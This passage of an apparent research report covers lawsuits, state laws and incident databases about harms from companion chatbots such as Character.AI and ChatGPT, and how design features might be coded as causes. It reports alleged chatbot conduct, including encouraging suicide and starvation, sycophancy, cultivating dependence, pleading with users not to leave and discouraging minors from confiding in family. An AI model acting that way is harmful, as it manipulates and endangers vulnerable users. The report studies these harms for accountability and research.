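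The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the whole suit. The judge let them rely on their users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. The judge reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a model do so. The judge drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company hands decisions to an AI.

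The civil liberties group FIRE objects in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that this analysis was cursory and that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. The law professor Eric Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope. Both are right that the ruling is fragile, because it is a preliminary decision by one trial judge and other courts don't have to follow it.

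The 2025 ruling was also never appealed in this case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that in January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and those of four other families. JURIST reports that the judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or seek to reopen the case. After the 2025 ruling, Character.AI had said that it looked forward to defending the merits, and Google had said that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app, as Futurism reported. Because the case settled, the court did not decide those defences or Garcia's claims about each feature.

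### Social media features, one at a time

The Florida judge drew partly on lawsuits that accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of addicting children. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in California, considered the alleged defects one by one instead of ruling on the platforms as a whole. For each defect, she asked whether fixing it would force a company to change what it published, and whether it resembled a flaw in a physical product.

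| Alleged defect | Could the design claim proceed? |
|---|---|
| Weak parental controls | Yes |
| Weak age checks | Yes |
| No tool for users to limit their own time | Yes |
| Accounts that are hard to delete | Yes |
| A feed with no end | No, because of Section 230 |
| Algorithms that promote addictive use | No, because of Section 230 |
| Notifications about other users' posts | No, because of Section 230 |
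| Timing of the platform's own notifications | No, because of the First Amendment |

Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. It should matter less for companion chatbots, because the company's own model generates their messages. Courts have already rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Garcia alleged that even the characters users write depend mainly on Character.AI's programming and training data.

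The last row is a bigger problem for plaintiffs who want to sue over messages that a chatbot sends first. Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that limiting a platform's own notifications would change when and how much the company speaks, and a rule about when a character may write "I missed you" looks similar. That obstacle might disappear if the Florida judge's doubts about whether chatbot output is speech prevailed. A chatbot's reply to a user's farewell is also hard to classify as design or speech, whereas a hard-to-find "delete my account" button is clearly design.

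A California state judge ruled differently in October 2023, rejecting product liability claims against the platforms but letting a negligence claim proceed. Stan puts social media verdicts at $375 million by June 2026. Those verdicts show that such cases can succeed before juries, but they are less informative about individual features than the 2023 ruling, because a jury can find a company liable without identifying which feature caused the harm.

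### Raine v. OpenAI and other private suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their sixteen-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and helped him plan his death. They blame five design features of GPT-4o for his dependence: memory that accumulated personal details, humanlike shows of empathy, sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going, and constant availability. They later alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm before Adam died.

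OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its court response, it said that he'd had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The main evidence so far is his conversation logs, which the two sides describe differently. The family says OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. Outside court, OpenAI acknowledged in the week of the lawsuit that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

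That acknowledgement is useful evidence about design because it comes from the maker and describes a lasting property of the system. But it concerns the safeguards and doesn't show that any of the five features made Adam dependent. Memory may be the easiest of the five to investigate, because OpenAI's records could show what ChatGPT had stored about him and which conversations received it. The trials of memory can't establish whether it made him dependent, since they found little effect on average attachment over a few weeks and tested nobody in his situation.

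Many more suits have followed. Stan counted over 20 against OpenAI in June 2026, and a California court has grouped many of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits. Two are by adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. The third concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old who died by suicide. All three allege that design defects let ChatGPT exploit people's vulnerabilities and make them dependent on it.

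The Habib case would severely test the distinction between an app and its ideas. His family's lawyers say that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. By their account, the harm came through ideas, which product liability usually doesn't cover. The lawyers also blame weak safeguards and a design meant to maximise engagement, so the case may depend largely on whether they can show how such a design produced those conversations. They say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death, which may rule out some other explanations but isn't a finding about ChatGPT.

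### Nine states against OpenAI

State governments have mostly made a different argument. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight suits share lawyers and long passages of text. Their main charge is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safer than it was, particularly to parents. The harms they list include encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, dangerous medical advice, and poor tax advice.

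To support this charge, the states cite design features, including sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Arizona also challenges the design directly, alleging that OpenAI built ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong use, including by children, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports. The state also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with their families.

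OpenAI replies that it has safeguards and continues to strengthen them. The states' evidence comes partly from whistleblowers and OpenAI's own public statements. The company's account of the GPT-4o update would help the states show that it released a flattering model after some testers had felt that something was off. But OpenAI described the flattery as a mistake, which fits careless testing better than a plan to make people dependent. No court has yet ruled on the eight states' allegations.

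A state that alleges deceptive marketing generally doesn't have to prove that a feature injured a particular person. That probably makes its case easier to win than the Raines', but also less useful for determining what causes incidents. For example, a court could decide that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety without deciding whether sycophancy had harmed anyone.

### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

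Kentucky was the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026 in a complaint with many allegations blacked out. He wants civil penalties and an order to stop the company from deploying what he calls "dangerous technology", according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*.

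On 7 October, Coleman filed a version without the redactions. Horwitz (2026) described it for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The state alleges that the company designed its products to entice children and put engagement ahead of their well-being. The newly visible examples are from 2025 and include a chatbot that insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation, and another that encouraged someone who was thinking about self-injury.

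The filing also discloses an email that a user sent to Character.AI's help centre in March 2025. The user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a child with a mental illness and told them to kill themselves. If the email is genuine, the company had received a specific warning by then. The email doesn't show what staff did about it, or which setting produced the chatbot's message.

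Character.AI didn't immediately respond to Reuters, though it has said it prioritises users' safety. Google, which Kentucky didn't sue, said it had played no part in developing the products. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the quoted chats are unclear. This matters because someone testing a chatbot may push it towards replies that few ordinary users would see.

Kentucky's main charge is about design, but its examples are messages the chatbot produced. Insulting a user isn't an obvious way to keep them attached, and the insults might come from a user-written character, a weak filter or text the model had imitated. Kentucky would need internal records, such as test results or training labels, to connect these messages to a preference for engagement.

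### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Those records may now be harder to obtain. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October, five days after Coleman's new filing. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company told the court high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities" had left it short of cash. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform at auction. The sale still needs the court's approval.

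It isn't yet clear what will happen to each pending case. Under the general rules, a bankruptcy filing pauses private lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims must seek payment alongside its other unsecured creditors. The pause doesn't automatically protect other defendants, such as founders or business partners. A government can usually continue a case that enforces public safety or consumer law, so Kentucky could still win an order or a penalty, though it couldn't collect the penalty outside the bankruptcy. A court can also let a buyer take a company's assets free of most old claims. Families who haven't settled may therefore recover little, and the new owner may have no reason to investigate what went wrong.

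The sale of Character.AI also affects whether the product's safeguards last. The company has barred under-18s from open-ended chat, but no court or law required this. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general warned in a notice to the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse such limits. Their investigation had found potential consumer protection and privacy violations, which no court has confirmed.

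### Laws that define or restrict features

No US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group wants Congress to create a duty of care, which would require companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm and publish safety test results. It says that many harms can be linked to features including memory and personification. There is decent evidence linking humanlike warmth to harm, but little for memory.

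States have acted first. New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered, so a company might escape the law by removing one. The definition names memory more directly than most lawsuits do. The law requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't restrict memory or unprompted questions.

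California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, defines companion chatbots more broadly, as AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human features and sustaining a relationship over repeated interactions. Customer service bots and some video game characters are exempt. Companies must have a protocol for suicidal content, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging greater engagement, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law therefore mostly adds warnings and crisis procedures without changing the products' engagement features.

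Laws added in 2026 include Connecticut's SB 5 and Washington's HB 2225. Washington's law, due to take effect in January 2027, addresses design features much more directly. For minors, it requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which include prompting a child to return for companionship, building a romantic bond, and simulating loneliness or guilt when the child wants to leave.

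China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025, and a final version appears to have taken effect in July 2026. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. It barred providers from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred companions from obstructing users who wanted to leave. Under the draft, large providers had to submit safety assessments to the authorities.

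| Feature | How these laws treat it |
|---|---|
| Romantic and relationship-seeking behaviour | Part of California's definition; Washington restricts romantic bonds with minors |
| Persistent memory | Part of New York's definition |
| Messages the chatbot sends first | Washington restricts prompts to return, for minors; New York's definition includes unprompted emotional questions |
| Manipulative farewells | Washington restricts simulated distress, for minors; China's draft barred obstruction of users who want to leave |

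A ban on obstructing exits is easier to enforce than a ban on making dependence a design goal. A regulator could check for obstruction with simulated users, much as De Freitas and colleagues audited goodbyes, but an outsider can seldom prove what a company intended. Nobody has shown that manipulative farewells cause dependence, but lawmakers can reasonably restrict a feature that works against users' wishes before anyone has measured its long-term effects.

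Neither New York's law nor California's requires companies to report individual incidents. From July 2027, companies covered by California's SB 243 must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for handling suicidal thoughts. A company could comply without revealing whether its chatbot had remembered those users, messaged them first or pressed them to stay.

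## How incident databases code causes today

Few laws require companies to report individual incidents, so counts of companion chatbot incidents depend mostly on public databases, which draw largely on news stories. Researchers commonly use three. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository accept cases from the public, and people review each one. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects and classifies news stories automatically.

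### What each scheme classifies

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between schemes that classify why an incident happened and schemes that classify what harm it caused. The first group includes the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy and the MIT causal taxonomy, and the second includes the MIT domain taxonomy and the harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The AI Incident Database hosts all four, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

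A design feature helps explain why an incident happened, so the natural place to record it would be GMF or the MIT causal taxonomy.

Pittaras and McGregor (2022) describe how GMF works in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. An annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation, which news reports nearly always make clear. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer how the system was probably built, for instance with a transformer neural network. Finally, the annotator infers the technical cause of the failure, such as "distributional bias", a type of skew in a system's data. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential" and links it to the passages that support it.

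Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. In their first batch of 41 incidents, just over half of the labels were only "potential", and the average incident had nearly four technical causes. Allowing several causes and marking the uncertain ones would suit companion incidents. But GMF's causes are technical faults that make a system misbehave, and a companion that pleads with users because it was instructed to has no such fault. This limit may not be permanent, since annotators can add new labels to GMF, and Pittaras and McGregor planned to include perspectives from outside engineering.

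CSET defines AI harm as actual or potential harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. It separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which would probably include emotional dependence. According to the AI Incident Database, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues then review their work. The closest thing to a code for cause is a field in the database's *csetv1 annotator 3* that records whether the technology's behaviour can be linked to the harm, with the options yes, no or maybe.

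The MIT causal taxonomy has three fields: the entity responsible (human, AI or other), the intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and the timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). A companion domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven broad areas, such as misinformation or human-computer interaction. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, software generated the classifications. MIT publishes them separately in its AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, with scores for severity of harm and confidence in the analysis.

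The OECD monitor records the type of harm, the people affected, the industry and the system's task. It has no field for the cause, though each entry includes a short AI-written explanation of why the event counts as an incident.

### Sewell Setzer's death in the databases

The AI Incident Database covers Sewell Setzer's death as *Incident 826*. Its editors have applied only the MIT taxonomy to it, so the GMF and CSET codes in the table are illustrative. They come from applying those schemes' definitions to the account in his mother's lawsuit, not from any database.

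| Scheme | Field | Code | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal | Companionship and role-play (known) | Illustrative |
| GMF | Method | Transformer neural network (known) | Illustrative |
| GMF | Technical failure | Weak response to signs of suicide risk (potential) | Illustrative |
| CSET | Behaviour linked to the harm | Maybe | Illustrative |
| CSET | Identifiable victim | Yes | Illustrative |
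| CSET | Kind of harm | Tangible, to physical health | Illustrative |
| MIT causal | Entity | AI | Published |
| MIT causal | Intent | Unintentional | Published |
| MIT causal | Timing | Post-deployment | Published |
| MIT domain | Domain | Human-computer interaction | Published |
| MIT domain | Subdomain | Overreliance and unsafe use | Published |
| OECD monitor | Harm types | Physical (death), psychological | Published |
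| OECD monitor | People affected | Children | Published |
| OECD monitor | Industries | Consumer services; media, social platforms and marketing | Published |
| OECD monitor | System's task | Interaction support/chatbots, content generation | Published |
| OECD monitor | Business function | Other | Published |

Two of the illustrative codes are debatable. The CSET link is coded "maybe" because the case settled before anyone tested the evidence at trial, though an annotator who relied on the chat log might choose "yes". The GMF failure is coded as a missing safeguard because that is the easiest part of the lawsuit to describe as a technical fault. The lawsuit also blamed the characters' humanlike mannerisms, but those seem to have worked as the company intended.

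None of the codes in the table names a design feature. "Overreliance and unsafe use" comes closest, but it describes what the user did. Among the published entries, only the OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024) mentions design. Its explanation attributes the injury to the AI's "design and use".

That wording looks accidental, because the OECD monitor has at least two other entries about the same death and their explanations differ. *14-Year-Old’s Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024) cites the chatbot's use and the emotional companionship it provided. *AI Chatbot Incident Spurs Calls for App Store Accountability* (2025) cites chatbots that encourage harmful behaviour, along with problems in app stores. A researcher who searched the explanations for "design" might find one of these entries and miss the others.

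The AI Incident Database has some duplication too. It lists Sewell as a victim again in entry 951, alongside a teenager from Texas. Entry 1209, which concerns Juliana Peralta, who also died after using Character.AI, shows no classification.

### When the MIT codes reverse

The MIT codes for Incident 826 fit if the cause was a message. A chatbot wrote the message, the product was already in public use, and nobody appears to have wanted the boy to die. But a coder could instead treat the cause as the company's decision to build characters that talk like people and form romantic bonds.

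| Field | If the message is the cause | If the design is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | Human |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Pre-deployment, if the feature was there at launch |
| Intent | Unintentional | Depends on which harm the coder has in mind |

The entity code reverses completely, because a design decision is something people make.

Timing is harder to code. The AI Incident Database describes pre-deployment risks as those that arise before a system is fully developed and in use, and treats deployment as the point when end users have the product. A feature present at launch would count as pre-deployment. But companies keep changing these products after launch. For example, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past conversations when hundreds of millions of people were already using it, so that feature would be coded as "human" and "post-deployment". A coder could also choose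 "other", which includes risks that may occur both before and after deployment.

The Intent field may not change at all. It records whether the risk appears as an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that tunes a chatbot for engagement might expect users to grow attached but not expect a suicide. The same design decision would therefore be coded as intentional if the coder was considering dependence and unintentional if the coder was considering the suicide.

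So coders who agree on the facts of an incident can still choose opposite MIT codes for who caused it, and often for when. When researchers add up the codes, a hundred incidents coded "AI, post-deployment" would suggest that companies should work on what their models write, while the same hundred coded "human, pre-deployment" would point to product decisions. Neither total would show which decisions, because "human, pre-deployment" covers both programming errors and the design of a romantic character. In the invented case of the student, that code would cover the sadness instruction without identifying it.

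Part of the problem is that the MIT taxonomy's creators designed it to classify risks, as Sidhu and colleagues note, rather than to code incidents. The entity field holds whichever party a text presents as the main cause, which works for a paper describing one risk. Incident 826, however, has 38 reports. An article about the chatbot's last message and a complaint about the app's design present different causes, and the software had to choose one.

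The AI Incident Database hosts several coding schemes side by side, which is a sensible response to honest disagreement. This would help more with companion chatbot incidents if each code came with a note on what the coder thought the cause was.

### Coding 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to code causes by hand, includes a category for design. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

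The coders gave each incident one code for harm to the individual child, where the reports allowed it, and one for harm to a wider group. They also assigned it a single primary failure mode, defined as the "proximal mechanism" most directly implicated in the harm. If the reports described several failures, the coders recorded the one closest to the harm.

| Family of failure modes | Incidents | Most common type |
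|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and contextual deployment | 779 | Violation of contextual norms (398) |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | Poor robustness or reliability (128) |
| Privacy and information handling | 59 | Privacy leakage |

The design category, "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", belongs to the first family and was the primary failure in 146 incidents, or 11%. Jiao and colleagues conclude that harm to children occurs most often alongside misuse of AI or failures in deploying and governing it, and less often alongside model defects. They describe this as an association, not a causal finding.

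Sewell Setzer's death is one of their three worked examples. They coded the individual harm as loss of life, the wider harm as damage to public health, and the primary failure as overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design. They also noted that the app didn't direct him to crisis support and that it offered emotionally intimate conversation to a minor, but the dataset doesn't count these two contributing failures. Jiao and colleagues point out that an emotionally intimate relationship with a chatbot can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold, so a check on individual messages could miss it.

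This is a better account of the case than the MIT codes give, and the coders reached it from public reports. Coders who rely on news coverage therefore don't have to blame the message. But the category still combines two causes, overreliance by users and misleading humanlike design by companies, and the count of 146 doesn't separate them. It also doesn't show whether the design was a romantic persona, a claim to be human or something else.

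The category probably also misses some companion incidents. Of the 409 incidents in which the child suffered psychological harm, 49 had this category as their primary failure and 117 had "violation of contextual norms". The team used the second code for Snapchat's chatbot My AI, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A companion app that let a child start a romance could reasonably fit either category. Even the Setzer case was awkward to place, since the worked example codes the harm as physical but the paper later lists the case as typical of its psychological cluster.

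To check reliability, two coders independently annotated the same 150 incidents before discussing them. The team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders scored 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, so they disagreed about failure modes roughly a third as often as chance would predict. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues call everything that depends on the failure codes provisional. The coders agreed least on whether an incident violated contextual norms or broke a rule, and on whether a use was improper or malicious. Since each pair falls within one family, the family totals are probably more reliable than the counts for individual types.

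The concept of a failure mode creates a deeper difficulty. Jiao and colleagues borrowed it from safety engineering, where it means the specific way a system departs from its intended function. They reasonably extended it to cover companions that cause harm while working as designed, but a coder who applied the definition strictly would leave those companions out.

The word "design" also means different things in different datasets. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, assigning each incident every failure mode that applied. Their design category covers 112 incidents involving problematic data collection, poor training data or heavy use of resources. A lawsuit over scraped copyrighted text would count as a design failure, while a companion that begged users to stay would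 fall under another category. The "design" counts from the two studies therefore can't be meaningfully added together.

### Labels and counts based on replies

Some researchers have built their datasets around what the chatbot wrote. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) paired each chatbot action with the outcome for the user. They collected 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, and had the language model GPT-5 write the labels.

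In the Setzer case, the coded actions include sexual grooming, cultivating dependence and sending romantic messages that encouraged self-harm, and the coded outcome is his suicide. In another case, a 28-year-old caregiver became distressed when Ani, a companion in the chatbot Grok, went offline for three days. That label comes closer to describing a design feature, because it includes both Ani's constant emotional availability and its sudden absence. None of the 18 labels includes stored memory, messages the chatbot sent first or replies to goodbyes.

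The set is also smaller than it looks, because at least two men appear twice under different conditions and one "case" consists of tests in which people posed as vulnerable teenagers.

These labels suit the researchers' purpose. They used the 18 pairs as templates for 2,160 scenarios, ran them with four language models, and had another model judge whether each reply made the simulated user's situation better or worse. About 37% of the judged replies made it worse. A simulation like this needs descriptions of harmful replies to reproduce, and it can't represent a notification that brings someone back to the app at midnight.

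*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of incident databases. A rise in reports could mean that AI has become more harmful, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. The framework estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, then compares the trends.

In their main case study, the team tried to estimate how many conversations each year involved a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The databases were little help. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but only six of the twelve were about individual people. The rest were safety tests and general stories. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025,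 but after the team removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The researchers therefore built their estimates from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often different models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures with estimates of how many people in the US use chatbots:

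| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

The total number of bad responses rose, but the rate fell by nearly half. The framework's label for this pattern is "Mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, the estimated probability was 58.6% for "Mitigating" and 9.8% for "Escalating", with the rest for no clear classification.

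These estimates assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. That assumption is weakest for companion chatbots, because they did much worse than general ones in the simulated adolescent emergencies that Virginia's technology commission cited. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their average may hide such differences and suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for character platforms.

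More seriously for the study of design features, the case study treats the number of conversations as exposure, a factor external to the product. Suppose a companion app starts sending affectionate messages every evening, and its users come to confide in it twice as often instead of talking to friends. If the share of bad replies stays the same, the analysis will show twice the exposure, as if the app had become more popular, and no change in how harmful it is. If the replies also improve a little, the trend will count as "Mitigating".

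An analyst using the framework could avoid this by choosing which people count as at risk and what counts as exposure. For example, the analyst could compare self-harm among users of apps with and without evening messages, but nobody seems to have the data to do that.

### Why outputs dominate

Much of the explanation is practical. A bereaved parent can find the chat log on a phone and a reporter can quote it, but neither can see the system prompt, the notification rule or the test that led the company to keep a feature. Nearly all the reports listed under Incident 826 are news articles, and at least two open by quoting the chatbot telling the boy to "come home". The list also includes his mother's complaint, which describes the app's design at length, but the database's summary of her claims mentions only missing safeguards.

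Sidhu and colleagues list what an investigator would need to find the causes of an incident, including conversation logs, design changes made after launch, documented safeguards, and records of who approved what. Companies hold nearly all of this information. Li and colleagues suggest that design and development problems are under-reported partly because companies have no duty or incentive to publicise what they find.

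How databases define an incident adds to the bias. AIAAIC's definition requires a "sudden" event, and Li and colleagues note that harms which build up over time are unlikely to appear in such collections. Dependence usually develops over months and tends to enter the record only when something dramatic happens, such as a death or a lawsuit. By then, the last message is the most striking fact available. Coding rules can also add to the bias. CSET ties harm to the system's behaviour, and Jiao and colleagues' coders had to choose the failure closest to the harm. Better evidence from companies would not fix this unless the rules also changed.

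Mandatory reporting does little to fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, and California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, these and a similar New York law were the only rules anywhere that required AI-specific incident reports.

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, who developed a harm taxonomy for AIAAIC, argue in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) that such schemes tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases. Most of the schemes here come from people who wanted to track harms or technical faults, so it is not very surprising that they leave out product features. Jiao and colleagues want companies to disclose incidents involving children in a standard form. Their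 proposed fields are the child's age band, the deployment context, whether the AI depicted the child, whether the child used the system, and the type of provider, none of which requires a company to mention that its chatbot had a memory.

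## When a feature counts as a cause of a single incident

Anyone who codes a design feature as a cause has to judge what happened to one person, whereas trials compare groups. Epidemiologists and courts have faced this problem for decades, for example when a smoker develops lung cancer. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter for US judges, distinguishes general causation, which means that an agent can cause a disease, from specific causation, which means that it did cause the disease in a particular person.

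To claim that a feature caused a single incident, an investigator needs evidence that the feature can cause that kind of harm and that it did so in this case. An investigator might rule out family trouble, illness and exam stress, and still be wrong to blame a chatbot's memory if memory can't cause that kind of harm. There is good trial evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour increases sadness when conversations end, but no trial has shown that any of the four features causes self-injury. Even a proven general effect wouldn't prove that the feature caused a particular incident, because some people who had the feature would have come to harm without it. Green and colleagues say that applying group results to one person goes beyond the limits of epidemiology, although courts regularly do it.

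### Messages as links in the chain

Under the but-for test, a feature is a cause of an incident if the incident would not have happened without it. In the invented case of the student, without the instruction to show sadness, the character would probably have said good night, and she would probably have slept and sat her exam. The instruction therefore passes the test for the missed exam, as do the timing of the exam and perhaps the stored remark about her father. All of these are contributing factors, but passing the test doesn't make any of them the main cause.

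The same feature can be a well-supported cause of one harm in an incident and a doubtful cause of another. Her self-injury in the spring happened during an outage, when the character wasn't sending anything. To trace it to the sadness instruction, an investigator would have to show that the pleas led to many late nights, that she lost friends because of them, that she came to depend on the character, and that this dependence made the outage unbearable. If each step had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all four were right would be 41%.

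The instruction worked by producing the message, so a company wouldn't rule out the instruction by showing that the message kept her awake. Green and colleagues describe a cause as a necessary link in a chain of events, and a chain can have several. The message would be a rival explanation only if the chatbot would have written it without the instruction. This could happen if the model had learned the same clingy behavior from fiction, so an investigator should run the character without the instruction and measure how often it still pleads.

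### The probability of necessity

Statisticians have a measure for specific causation. The probability of necessity is the probability that a person who had the feature and came to harm would have escaped the harm without the feature. Nobody can observe the same person both ways, but a trial can set a minimum. If *p*₁ is the risk of harm with the feature and *p*₀ is the risk without it, then

probability of necessity ≥ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

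Suppose that 30 in 1,000 people come to harm with a feature and 20 in 1,000 without it. At least 10 of the 30 would not have come to harm without the feature, so the bound is 10/30, or about 0.33. If the feature lowers the average risk, the formula gives a negative number and the bound is zero.

The calculation assumes that the two groups were alike to begin with, which random assignment makes likely. Applying the result to a particular person also assumes that they resemble the people in the study. The bound is exact if the feature never protects anyone, a condition statisticians call monotonicity. If the feature protected 5 people in the example from harm, it must have harmed 15 others to produce a net increase of 10. The true probability would then be 15/30, or 0.5.

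*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) notes that writers on attribution rarely state these assumptions. Some US courts have required a doubling of risk as proof that an exposure harmed a particular plaintiff, because a doubling puts the minimum probability that the exposure caused the harm at 0.5, or "more probable than not". A smaller increase doesn't show that the feature probably made no difference, because the formula gives only a minimum. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) argues that even the best possible data on a group would leave a range of possible values for this probability in an individual case.

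### A calculation from the steering-vector trial

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is one of the few sources of suitable numbers for a companion feature. The harm here is the pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. For warm chatbots compared with cold ones, the number needed to harm was 23 and the odds ratio was 1.28, which gives two equations:

*p*₁ − *p*₀ = 1/23

[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] = 1.28

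Solving the equations gives a risk of about 25.1% with a warm chatbot and 20.7% with a cold one. A second solution, near 79% and 75%, does not fit the data because only 23% of all participants showed the pattern. Dividing the difference between the two risks, 1/23, by 0.251 gives a bound of about 0.17. The same method works for the combined condition, where the published figures are 11 and 1.70.

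| Comparison | Risk with | Risk without | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot against cold chatbot | 25% | 21% | 0.17 |
| Warm chatbot and emotional topics against cold chatbot and policy topics | 27% | 18% | 0.34 |

Among people who had a warm chatbot and developed the pattern, at least one in six would not have developed it with a cold one. For the combination of warmth and emotional conversation, the figure is at least one in three. Plausible ranges, worked back from the published *p*-values, are about 0% to 30% for the first bound and about 10% to 50% for the second.

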